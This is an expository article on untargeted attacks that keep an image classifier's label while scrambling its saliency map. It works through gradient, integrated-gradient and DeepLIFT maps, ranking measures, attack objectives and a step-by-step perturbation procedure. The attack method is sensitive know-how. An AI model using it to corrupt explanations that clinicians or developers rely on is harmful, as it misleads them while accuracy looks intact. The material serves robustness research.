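# Untargeted attacks that scramble feature rankings in saliency maps

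## Saliency maps and what the attack sets out to change

A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each feature of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, matters to a classifier's output. Developers usually draw it as a heat map beside the picture, brightest where the scores are highest, and use it to check whether a network reached its label for sensible reasons. An untargeted attack on a saliency map changes the arrangement of the scores as much as the attacker can manage, while altering the picture too slightly for a viewer to notice and keeping the label the same.

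Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) introduce the attack in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* with examples that include a photograph of a monarch butterfly. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, labels the photograph "monarch" with 99.9% confidence. The authors then alter the photograph, changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range. The altered photograph looks the same, and SqueezeNet still labels it "monarch" with 99.9% confidence. The saliency map, however, changes a great deal, with its high scores shifting to parts of the picture that, in the authors' judgment, a human viewer would not consider salient.

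Ghorbani and colleagues describe how a changed saliency map, which hardly matters for a picture of a butterfly, could affect a patient's care. A classifier correctly labels a tissue image malignant, and the map gives high scores to one section of it. The clinician may examine that section, treat it, biopsy it, or look for similar features in other patients. A second image, indistinguishable from the first and also correctly labeled malignant, produces a map that highlights a different section. The clinician could then biopsy the wrong place, and monitoring only the classifier's accuracy would not reveal the problem because both labels are correct.

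The pathology case is hypothetical. The experiments on saliency maps used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labeled photographs. But researchers were already proposing clinical uses for such maps. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed them for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from retinal images. They suggested that specialists could use the maps to decide borderline grades.

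Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) circulated the attack as a preprint the same year, and Abid (2017) presented it at the Machine Deception workshop of the NIPS machine-learning conference. Ghorbani and colleagues published the final version in July 2019 in the proceedings of AAAI 2019, a general artificial-intelligence conference. The paper also covers influence functions, which explain a prediction in terms of training examples instead of pixels. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) traces the study of "attributional robustness" ("attribution" is another name for a saliency map) to attacks of this kind.

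### The class score and the simple gradient

An image classifier ends in one number per class, the class scores $S_1, S_2, \dots$. A last step, the softmax, turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The 99.9% above is such a probability. The saliency methods discussed here start one step earlier, from the pre-softmax score $S_c$ of the predicted class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the probability of a class rises whenever the scores of the other classes fall, even if its own score stays the same. They were discussing how to generate images that maximize a class's score, but the point also applies to saliency maps. A map of the probability would mix pixels that count for "monarch" with pixels that count against "llama". The pre-softmax score remains the usual starting point,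 and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses it for classifiers with several classes.

If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, the size of each weight would measure how important its pixel is, and the map would be the same for every picture. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum over the whole space of pictures, but very close to a given picture, a weighted sum approximates it well. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and the list of these derivatives is the gradient.

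The simple gradient method ranks pixels by the absolute size of their derivatives. One backward pass through the network, of the kind that training uses, computes all of them at once. A color picture has three derivatives per pixel, one for each channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. In the form that Ghorbani and colleagues attack, the score of feature $j$ is

$$R(x)_j = \frac{\left|\partial S_c(x)/\partial x_j\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i\right|}$$

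where $d$ is the number of features.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still teaches the gradient map in this way, and describes a high-scoring pixel as one that the network is "looking at". This is less precise than the mathematics, in which the derivative describes how a tiny change to the pixel would affect the score, starting from this exact picture. The derivative may be different for a slightly different picture, even if the score and the label barely change, and the attack exploits this.

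### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Gradients can misstate a feature's importance even when nobody tampers with the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ its derivative is zero, so the simple gradient gives the feature no importance, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

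Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), requires a reference input $x'$ that represents the absence of any signal; for pictures they suggest an all-black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual input and multiplies the average by the change in each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

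In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The IG scores of all features always add up to the difference between the class score at the input and at the reference, a property called completeness.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $M$ evenly spaced points:

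$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i - x'_i}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{M}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the toy function, five points give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 steps, with an average image as the reference instead of a black one. The choice of reference affects the map because any pixel that equals its reference value gets a score of zero whatever its gradient, so with a black reference, black pixels can never count as important.

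DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it doesn't follow a line between them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the method. It runs the network on both the reference and the input, measures how much each neuron's activation differs between the two, and passes the change in the score backward through the layers in proportion to those differences. The version of DeepLIFT under attack uses the paper's Rescale rule for activation functions.

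As an example of the rule, take one neuron with output $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ and reference $x = 0$, where the output is 0. An input of $x = 12$ gives an output of 2. The input has changed by 12 and the output by 2, so the rule assigns a multiplier of $2/12 = 1/6$, and the contribution of $x$ is $12 \times 1/6 = 2$, which equals the change in the output. Now suppose that $x = 4a + 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ come from the layer below and are both 2, with reference values of 0. Multiplying each weight by $1/6$ gives multipliers of $4 \times 1/6 = 2/3$ for $a$ and $2 \times 1/6 = 1/3$ for $b$. The contributions are then $4/3$ and $2/3$, which again add up to 2. Repeating this layer by layer gives the scores for the pixels.

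The gradient of this neuron jumps at the threshold, from 0 at $x = 9.9$ to 1 at $x = 10.1$, so a method that multiplies gradient by input assigns 0 to $x$ at the first point and 10.1 at the second. The Rescale contribution rises only from 0 to 0.1. Shrikumar and colleagues presented this smoothness as one of the advantages of DeepLIFT. It does not guarantee stable maps under small perturbations in a deep network, where many such neurons feed into one another and a small change in the picture can shift many of them together.

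For the single neuron, IG and DeepLIFT both give a contribution of 2, but in larger networks their scores can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same output for every input and showed that DeepLIFT assigns them different scores. IG always assigns them the same scores because it depends only on the function, not on how the layers implement it. Methods often disagree in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ordering. So there is no single "true" map for an attacker to corrupt. An attack changes the map that one stated method produces, and its success is evidence about that method on that network.

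### Why the scores become shares of a total

IG and DeepLIFT produce signed scores. In the retinal maps of Sundararajan and colleagues, for instance, the interior of a lesion received negative scores and its rim positive ones. Ghorbani and colleagues drop the sign, so both interior and rim count as important. They then divide each score by the sum of these unsigned scores over the whole image, so raw scores of 4, −3 and 1 become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125.

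Dividing by the total prevents an attack from succeeding just by shrinking every score. In this small example, an attacker trying to reduce the importance of the two leading pixels might find a nearby picture that halves every score, to 2, −1.5 and 0.5. The pair's raw importance would drop from 7 to 3.5, but the heat map would have the same pattern, the pixels would rank in the same order, and the pair would still hold 0.875 of the total. The attacker can lower that share only by moving importance onto the third pixel.

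A change in the shares does not guarantee a new ranking, because they could move to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 with the order intact.

Dropping the sign can also hide a reversal of the explanation. If a perturbation made every positive score negative without changing its size, the normalized map would be identical, and an evaluation based on it would show no change. But a doctor who reads positive scores as evidence for the disease would now read the same features as evidence against it. The attack on normalized maps therefore covers changes in how importance is distributed across features, but not changes in sign.

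### The attack as a constrained problem

Ghorbani and colleagues state the attack as an optimization problem. The network's weights are fixed, $x$ is the original picture, and the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ to add to it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(R(x),\, R(x+\delta)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Prediction}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{Prediction}(x)$$

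Here $D$ measures how dissimilar two maps are, for example by counting how many of the highest-scored pixels have dropped out of the leading group. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps it. Other work on adversarial inputs caps the overall length of the perturbation or the number of pixels that change. This attack caps the change to each pixel instead, to keep tight control over individual features. The cap still lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, and it only approximates what the attacker needs, which is that the two pictures look alike to a person.

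The second constraint applies only to the label, so the network's confidence can change. In the short version that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou wrote for NIPS 2017, the opening figure includes an original and a perturbed picture that are both labeled "hay", one with 66.2% confidence and the other with 99.6%. The AAAI version reports no significant change in confidence across its test images, so a gap that large may be unusual. Still, claiming that the network responded the same way to both pictures and that only the explanation changed requires checking the confidence scores as well as the label.

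Researchers still use this formulation to test new saliency methods. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) searches within a fixed radius for the perturbation that makes two maps most dissimilar. A penalty discourages changes to the prediction during the search, and a final check verifies that the prediction stayed the same.

To search efficiently, the attacker needs to know how the map responds to changes in the picture. The map consists of gradients, or something close to them, so its rate of change involves second derivatives of the network, and computing those exactly requires the architecture and weights. The attacker must also know which saliency method the victim uses and its settings, such as the reference input and the number of steps. For DeepLIFT, a copy of the network that only gives the same outputs would not be enough, because the scores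 depend on how the layers produce those outputs.

The attacker changes only the input image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) distinguishes such changes from changes to the model's parameters, which can also produce a misleading map but require control over the model. Ghorbani and colleagues note that measurement bias could also produce small systematic perturbations, without any attacker. The attack's solution can then be read as the worst case, the largest change in the map that any error within the budget could cause.

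Two related attacks use similar methods for different goals. An attack on the label, which Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated in 2013, searches for a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies. An attack aimed at a chosen map keeps the label but shifts the saliency map toward a result the attacker has picked. Ghorbani and colleagues, for example, moved the high scores for a correctly classified trailer truck onto a cloud above it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any map that is far enough from the original. The 2017 preprint uses these terms differently, applying "untargeted" to random noise and "targeted" to every perturbation that an optimizer has produced.

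## How a change in feature ranking becomes a quantity to optimize

The optimization problem does not specify $D$, the dissimilarity between the old map and the new one. There are standard measures of whether the same pixels still rank highest, whether the whole ordering survived, and whether the bright region is still in the same place. But most of these measures are useless to an attacker who searches by gradient steps, so the quantity an attack optimizes often differs from the one reported afterwards.

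### Four measures of change

A row of five pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the original saliency map is (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) and a perturbation changes it to (0.10, 0.15, 0.05, 0.30, 0.40).

Top-k intersection compares only the leading pixels. If $B$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored pixels in the original map and $B'$ is the same set in the new map, it is the share of $B$ that survives:

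$$\frac{|B \cap B'|}{k}$$

With $k=2$, pixels 1 and 2 rank highest before the attack and pixels 4 and 5 rank highest after it, so the intersection is 0. The measure does not depend on the order within the top $k$ or among the remaining pixels.

The top-$k$ overlap also depends on $k$. Two unrelated rankings of $d$ features share, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of their top $k$ by chance. Ghorbani and colleagues set $k$ to 1,000 for ImageNet and to 100 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, set it to 1,000 for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three color channels, or 3,072 values. If each value counts as a feature, unrelated maps would share about a third of their top 1,000, so top-$k$ figures from different papers are hard to compare.

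Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, uses the whole ordering. Let $r_j$ be the rank of feature $j$ in the original map and $r'_j$ its rank in the new one. When no two features tie,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j}(r_j - r'_j)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

The original ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the new ones are 4, 3, 5, 2, 1. The squared differences are 9, 1, 4, 4 and 16, which sum to 34, so $\rho = 1 - 204/120 = -0.70$. A value of 1 means the orderings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. Squaring gives large changes in rank extra weight. Pixel 5, which moves from last place to first, accounts for almost half of the sum.

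Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, counts pairs instead. For every pair of features it checks whether the two maps agree about which one matters more:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(R_i - R_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(R'_i - R'_j)$$

where $R$ is the original map and $R'$ the new one. Five pixels form ten pairs. The maps agree on two of them (pixel 1 beats pixel 3 in both, and so does pixel 2) and disagree on the other eight, so $\tau = (2-8)/10 = -0.60$. For $\rho$ and $\tau$ alike, a swap between two neighbors at the bottom of the ranking costs as much as a swap at the top, although a person reading the map would hardly notice the first.

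The center of mass is the average pixel position, weighted by importance. For a picture of width $W$ and height $H$,

$$C(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{H} R(x)_{i,j}\begin{pmatrix} i\\ j\end{pmatrix}$$

and the displacement is the distance between the old center and the new one, in pixels. In the row of five, the center starts at $0.40\cdot1+0.30\cdot2+0.15\cdot3+0.10\cdot4+0.05\cdot5 = 2.10$ and ends at 3.75, a displacement of 1.65. This measure takes account of where the pixels are and how much importance each one holds. The other three use only the order of the scores and would give the same values if the pixels sat anywhere else in the picture. (Some later measures of overlap give credit for near misses, but they belong to the dispute over what low scores mean.)

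### Why a ranking gives the attacker no direction

An attacker who knows the network improves a perturbation in small steps, and chooses each step from the derivatives of $D$ with respect to the pixel values. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j}\frac{\partial D}{\partial R_j}\,\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The first factor describes how the measure changes with the map, and the second, which comes from the network, describes how the map changes with the picture. If the first factor is zero for every feature, the whole sum is zero, no matter how sensitive the network is.

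For a measure that depends only on order, the first factor is zero almost everywhere. If a little importance moves from pixel 1 to pixel 2 in the original five-pixel map, giving (0.38, 0.32, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) or even (0.36, 0.34, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), the order stays the same and $\rho$ and $\tau$ are both still exactly 1. When both pixels have passed 0.35, they swap places, and $\rho$ drops to 0.90 and $\tau$ to 0.80 in a single jump. The derivative is zero before the jump, so the attacker can't use it to choose a step, and it is undefined at the jump. Top-k intersection is even flatter, since it doesn't change at this swap, where both pixels stay in the top two, but only when a pixel crosses the line between place $k$ and place $k+1$.

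The same obstacle arises wherever a program has to learn from a ranking. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) describes ranking as a piecewise constant function, whose derivatives are zero or undefined. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) identifies the same problem, and both papers offer smooth approximations of the ranking operation. Blondel and colleagues use theirs to build a differentiable version of Spearman's coefficient. *SoDeep* (2019) also obtains a differentiable Spearman loss, by training a separate network to predict ranks from scores. An attacker could use any of these in the search. Ghorbani and colleagues, whose 2017 preprint predates all three, used a simpler method.

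### What the two attacks optimize instead

The top-k attack fixes the set $B$ of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map and doesn't sort again. It lowers the importance that these pixels hold together, which means maximizing

$$D_{\text{top-}k} = -\sum_{j\in B} R(x+\delta)_j$$

This sum is smooth in the scores, with derivative −1 for each pixel in $B$ and 0 for every other pixel, so the attacker always has a direction to follow. Importance that leaves $B$ moves to other pixels, and when enough gathers on a few of them, they outrank the original top pixels. In the five-pixel example, the original top two pixels' share of the total importance falls from 0.70 to 0.25.

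The mass-center attack needs no stand-in because the center is already a weighted sum of the scores. It maximizes

$$D_{\text{center}} = \|C(x+\delta) - C(x)\|_2$$

Moving 0.01 of the importance from pixel 1 to pixel 5 shifts the center by 0.04, while moving it from pixel 1 to pixel 2 shifts it by only 0.01, so the derivatives favor long transfers. The distance has no derivative when the two centers coincide, because it has a kink at zero, like the absolute value function. A search from the unaltered picture starts at this point, so an implementation has to work around this, for instance by first adding a tiny random change.

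Ghorbani and colleagues chose this objective because they think the center of a heat map often captures the user's attention. They also report that how far the center moved matched the subjective impression of change better than rank correlation or top-k intersection did. They use Spearman's $\rho$ only to measure the result, and neither attack tries to lower it directly.

### Where the objectives and the measures disagree

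A substitute objective can improve while the measure it replaces stays the same. The table shows four changes to a five-pixel map, starting with the one worked out above. The second change starts from (0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.35), and the other three start from (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05).

| Change | New map | Top-2 intersection | Share of the old top two | τ | Center of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
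| Reshuffle | (0.10, 0.15, 0.05, 0.30, 0.40) | 0 | 0.70 → 0.25 | −0.60 | 2.10 → 3.75 |
| Symmetric move | (0.10, 0.35, 0.10, 0.35, 0.10) | 0 | 0.70 → 0.20 | −0.40 | 3.00 → 3.00 |
| Flattening | (0.28, 0.24, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14) | 1 | 0.70 → 0.52 | 1.00 | 2.10 → 2.64 |
| Boundary swap | (0.40, 0.22, 0.23, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.80 | 2.10 → 2.18 |

In the symmetric move, importance shifts from the two ends of the row to their inner neighbors. Both leading pixels are new, but the center hasn't moved because the two shifts cancel. An attacker who maximized displacement would gain nothing from this map, and a reader who judged the damage by displacement alone would conclude that nothing had changed. The same would happen in a real photograph if importance spread evenly outward from the middle.

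Flattening, by contrast, can raise both the top-k and mass-center objectives without changing the ranking. Every pixel keeps its rank, but the old top two lose a quarter of their combined importance, which raises the top-k objective substantially. The center of mass also moves by more than half a pixel, which raises the mass-center objective.

The boundary swap replaces one of the two leading pixels but lowers the old top two's share only to 0.62. An attacker minimizing the top-k sum would therefore choose the flattened map, which leaves the intersection at 1, over the swapped map, which cuts it to 0.5. The sum falls by the same amount whichever leading pixel loses a given amount of importance, while the intersection falls only when a pixel leaves the top k, and the easiest pixel to push out is usually the one that barely made it in.

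Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, try to stay closer to the ranking by working with gaps. For each pair of a top-k feature $i$ and another feature $j$, they take the difference between the two scores, which turns negative when the pair swaps places. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, a workshop paper on the same method, describe an attack called ERAttack that minimizes the sum of all these gaps:

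$$\sum_{i\in B}\sum_{j\notin B}\big(R(x+\delta)_i - R(x+\delta)_j\big)$$

When a map's scores add up to one, this objective is equivalent to that of the top-k attack. If the leaders hold a share $T$ of the total, each of the $k$ leaders appears in $d-k$ pairs and each of the other features in $k$ pairs, so the sum equals $(d-k)T - k(1-T) = dT - k$. In the reshuffle, it falls from 1.5 to −0.75 as $T$ falls from 0.70 to 0.25. The objectives differ only when the scores are not shares of a fixed total. Chen and colleagues use signed derivatives of the class probability, which have no fixed total, so their attacker can reduce the sum by raising the other features' scores as well as by lowering the leaders' scores.

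Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sum of gaps therefore has the same weakness as the top-k sum. Their search can reach a stationary point, where no small step reduces the sum further, without flipping any pair. In their theoretical analysis, they treat each gap as a separate objective, drop any gap that will not shrink further, and ask how many steps an attacker needs to flip the first pair. They add that in practice minimizing the plain sum is enough to attack some explanations.

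Ordinary distance between maps is a worse guide to changes in ranking. The boundary swap is closer to the original map than the flattened map is (a Euclidean distance of 0.11 against 0.17), but only the boundary swap changes the ranking. In an image example from Chen and colleagues, one perturbed map is 0.10 from the original and keeps 92% of the top 50 features, while another is only 0.07 away and keeps 36%. They also report that, in their experiments, the gap-based attack manipulates the top features more effectively than an attack that maximizes the squared error between maps. This favors objectives that single out the leading features, even if those objectives are imperfect.

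### Pearson correlation and cosine similarity

People who defend saliency maps against these attacks have the same problem as the attackers. They need a derivative to train a network whose maps keep their feature rankings under perturbation, and rank correlations don't provide one.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, replace them with the Pearson correlation, which compares how far each score lies from its map's average:

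$$\mathrm{PCC}(R,R') = \frac{\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)(R'_j-\bar R')}{\sqrt{\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (R'_j-\bar R')^2}}$$

They turn the Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) into a loss, $1 - (\mathrm{PCC}+1)/2$, which is 0 for perfectly correlated maps and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. They justify this briefly, calling PCC a good proxy for Kendall's $\tau$ and top-k intersection, which they cannot use directly because neither is differentiable. Spearman's $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so replacing the ranks with the scores is a natural way to make it smooth.

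Wang and Kong prefer cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two maps as vectors:

$$\cos(R,R') = \frac{\sum_j R_j R'_j}{\|R\|_2\,\|R'\|_2}$$

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two maps after subtracting each map's mean. This changes the scale considerably for maps of unsigned scores, because their cosine can never be negative. The reshuffle, which nearly reverses the order of the pixels, has a $\tau$ of −0.60 and a Pearson correlation of −0.68, but its cosine is 0.50, which could be mistaken for moderate agreement.

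Wang and Kong object that the Pearson correlation is unstable when a map's scores are all nearly equal, because a tiny change in the scores can then move it from 1 to −1. For example, the five-pixel maps (0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19) and (0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21) look almost the same and have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but their Pearson correlation is −1. The objection is fair if the aim is to compare how the maps look. It is weaker if the aim is to imitate a rank correlation, which is also low for these maps ($\tau$ = −0.70). The order of nearly equal scores is itself unstable, so a faithful proxy for rank correlation should be unstable too.

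Wang and Kong support their choice of cosine partly with a simulation. They fixed one vector with 10,000 entries, drew a thousand random ones, and plotted $\tau$ against each alternative measure. Cosine rose with $\tau$, while the Pearson correlations were scattered more randomly. They also show three perturbed versions of a picture whose maps have the same sum of absolute differences from the original map. The maps' values of $\tau$ still vary widely, and their cosines vary with $\tau$.

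### How cosine relates to Kendall's τ

Wang and Kong also prove a theorem. Let $Y$ be the map of the original picture, and let $X$ and $X'$ be the maps of two perturbed versions, with no negative scores in any of them. Suppose one can get from $X$ to $X'$ by a chain of steps, each of which either exchanges two entries or multiplies one entry by a factor between 0 and 1, and suppose that no step raises the cosine with $Y$. Then

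$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau(X,Y)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(X',Y)\big]$$

The perturbed map with the higher cosine also has the higher expected $\tau$, where the expectation is over random choices of $Y$ that satisfy the cosine condition.

The proof covers the two kinds of step separately, starting with one that exchanges entries $p$ and $q$ of $X$, where $x_p > x_q$. Writing out both cosines shows that the exchange lowers the cosine only if $(x_p - x_q)(y_p - y_q) > 0$, which means that $Y$ also ranks $p$ above $q$. In that case, $X$ and $Y$ agree on the order of this pair before the exchange and disagree after it. The exchange can also affect pairs that combine $p$ or $q$ with a third entry whose score in $X$ lies between $x_p$ and $x_q$, but checking the possible positions of that entry in $Y$ shows that these pairs never offset the lost agreement. So an exchange lowers $\tau$ for every $Y$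 for which it lowers the cosine, not just on average.

The result is weaker for shrinking an entry. Wang and Kong consider shrinking the largest entry until it drops just below the second largest, which changes the order of only that pair. The cosine condition then implies $y_1 \ge K y_2$ for a positive constant $K$ that depends on $X$ and on the factor. If $K$ is at least 1, the first entry of $Y$ must rank at least as high as the second, and the step cannot raise $\tau$. If $K$ is smaller, either entry may rank higher, and the proof shows only that the first is larger with probability at least 1/2. This relies on the assumption that the two entries are equally likely to be the larger in a randomly chosen $Y$, which treats the pixels of a picture as interchangeable.

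Because of these assumptions, the theorem describes an average over many cases, whereas an attacker works on one picture with one fixed $Y$. In a single case, the relationship can reverse. The boundary swap has a higher cosine with the original than the flattened map does (0.98 against 0.95), but a lower $\tau$ (0.80 against 1.00). The Pearson correlation puts the two maps in the same order as $\tau$. It is 0.92 for the boundary swap and exactly 1 for the flattened map, where every score has moved the same fraction of the way toward the average.

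The existence of the chain of steps is also an assumption. Finding a chain for a given pair of maps is a combinatorial search, and Wang and Kong tested it only on small vectors, finding one at least 80% of the time for up to 10 entries. They point out that the number of possible chains grows drastically with the number of entries, which makes it plausible, though they don't prove it, that a chain usually exists for maps with thousands of pixels.

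### Which papers attack with these quantities and which only train

Neither correlation has replaced the top-k sum as the standard objective for attacking a trained network. *FAR* uses the Pearson loss for attacks only during training. In each round, the program searches for the nearby picture whose IG map correlates least with the original's, then adjusts the network to increase that correlation. To test the trained network, Ivankay and colleagues instead use an attack based on the summed importance of the top $k$ features, and they report top-k intersection and Kendall's $\tau$.

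Wang and Kong use cosine only in the training loss. They write down the corresponding attack, a search for the perturbation that maximizes $1-\cos$, but skip it to save time. Instead, they train the network to keep the cosine high on images that existing training methods have already perturbed to disturb its predictions. They again evaluate with a top-k attack, using 200 steps, and measure the outcome with $\tau$. Because this attack doesn't optimize cosine, the evaluation is a reasonable check that the network has not merely learned to resist attacks on its training objective. It leaves open how the network would fare against an attack that maximizes $1-\cos$.

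Chen and colleagues use the gaps on both sides, to attack a network and to train it. In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020), another training paper, Spearman's $\rho$, Kendall's $\tau$ and top-k intersection all serve as measures of the result, as $\rho$ and top-k intersection do in the original attack paper. (Wang and Kong count the original paper among those that use Kendall's $\tau$, but its rank correlation is Spearman's.)

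A third use of cosine is to bound how much any attacker could change the map. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, use Euclidean or cosine distance as $D$ and estimate its largest value within the budget, assuming that the map changes almost linearly near the picture. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, drop that assumption and prove a lower limit on the cosine for maps averaged over many random perturbations of the input. They justify using cosine by calling it the most suitable alternative to $\tau$. However, a limit on the cosine does not guarantee that the ranking is preserved, since the boundary swap would satisfy a guarantee of 0.97 even with half of its leading group replaced.

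## The attack procedure step by step

Ghorbani and colleagues use the same loop for the top-k attack and the mass-center attack, changing only the formula for $D$. The loop takes the picture $x$, the budget $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of iterations $P$.

1. Compute the saliency map of the original picture and store what $D$ needs from it: the set $B$ of leading pixels, or the center of mass. Start the search at the picture itself, $x^0 = x$.
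2. Compute the map of the current picture $x^{p-1}$, and $D$ from that map.
3. Differentiate $D$ with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $D$:
$$x^p = x^{p-1} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x, x^{p-1})\big)$$
5. Clip the result. Any pixel now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $P$ new pictures. Return the one with the largest $D$ among those that keep the original label.

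Step 4 keeps only the sign of each derivative because the budget caps each pixel separately. A small step $s$ changes $D$ by about $\sum_i s_i\,\partial D/\partial x_i$. If no pixel may move by more than $\alpha$, each term is largest when its pixel moves the full $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used the same idea in 2014 to change a network's label in a single step, and later attacks on labels repeated the step many times. The derivatives are accurate only near the current picture, so taking many small steps lets the search correct its direction. A step can also overshoot and lower $D$, so the procedure returns the best picture it has found rather than the last.

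### A run with two pixels

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the changes to two pixels of a picture, and suppose that the class score near the picture is

$$S = 3u_1 + 2u_2 + 0.1\,u_1u_2$$

plus a constant. The gradient is $(3 + 0.1u_2,\; 2 + 0.1u_1)$. At the unaltered picture it equals $(3, 2)$, so the normalized map is (0.6, 0.4) and pixel 1 leads. The attacker runs the top-k attack with $k=1$.

Write $g$ for the gradient, $G$ for the sum of its absolute values and $T$ for the share of importance that the leading pixels hold. Differentiating the normalized map gives

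$$v_j = \frac{\partial D}{\partial g_j} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g_j)}{G}\times\begin{cases} T-1 & \text{if } j \in B\\ T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The coefficient is negative for the top-ranked features and positive for the rest, so the attacker tries to shrink their derivatives and enlarge the others. To find how to change the pixel values, the attacker multiplies the vector of coefficients $v$ by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the score, which describes how the gradient changes as the pixels change. This gives $\nabla_x D = Hv$.

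In the example, $v = (-0.08, 0.12)$, and $H$ has 0.1 off the diagonal and 0 on it, so $Hv = (0.012, -0.008)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first step raises pixel 1 by 0.5 and lowers pixel 2 by 0.5. The gradient becomes (2.95, 2.05) and the map (0.59, 0.41). Later steps have the same signs. The two pixels tie after ten steps, and pixel 2 leads from the eleventh. After sixteen steps, both changes have reached the budget of 8 and the map is (0.44, 0.56). From then on, clipping cancels every step. The class score has risen by only 1.6, because the effects of the two changes on it nearly cancel.

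In a deep network the Hessian depends on the picture, so the signs can flip during the search and pixel values may move up and down. A color picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its Hessian has more than 22 billion entries. The attacker never has to compute the full matrix, because a backward pass through the gradient computation produces the product $Hv$ directly.

### The published settings

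Ghorbani and colleagues ran all their iterative attacks with $P = 300$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and computed IG with $M = 100$ points. At half a gray level per step, a pixel can reach the budget of 8 in 16 steps and cross the whole allowed range, from 8 below its original value to 8 above, in 32. A pixel can therefore cross that range several times during the attack, so the step size and number of steps are unlikely to limit the search.

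The printed algorithm doesn't round pixel values or keep them between 0 and 255. Its steps of half a level produce fractional values, which an 8-bit image file can't store, and a pixel that starts at 250 could end at 258. An attacker who has to supply an image file would need to round and clip the values, then check that the saliency map still differs from the original.

In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) adapted the code that Ghorbani and colleagues released. Among other changes, they replaced the clipping function in step 5 with a projection that bounds the total perturbation. Clipping and projection are the same operation when the budget caps each pixel separately, so this change would matter only if the released function did something other than the printed step, such as limiting each move on its own. Wang and colleagues do not describe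 the function they replaced, so when reusing the code it is safer to measure the largest pixel change in the final picture than to assume that it equals $\varepsilon$.

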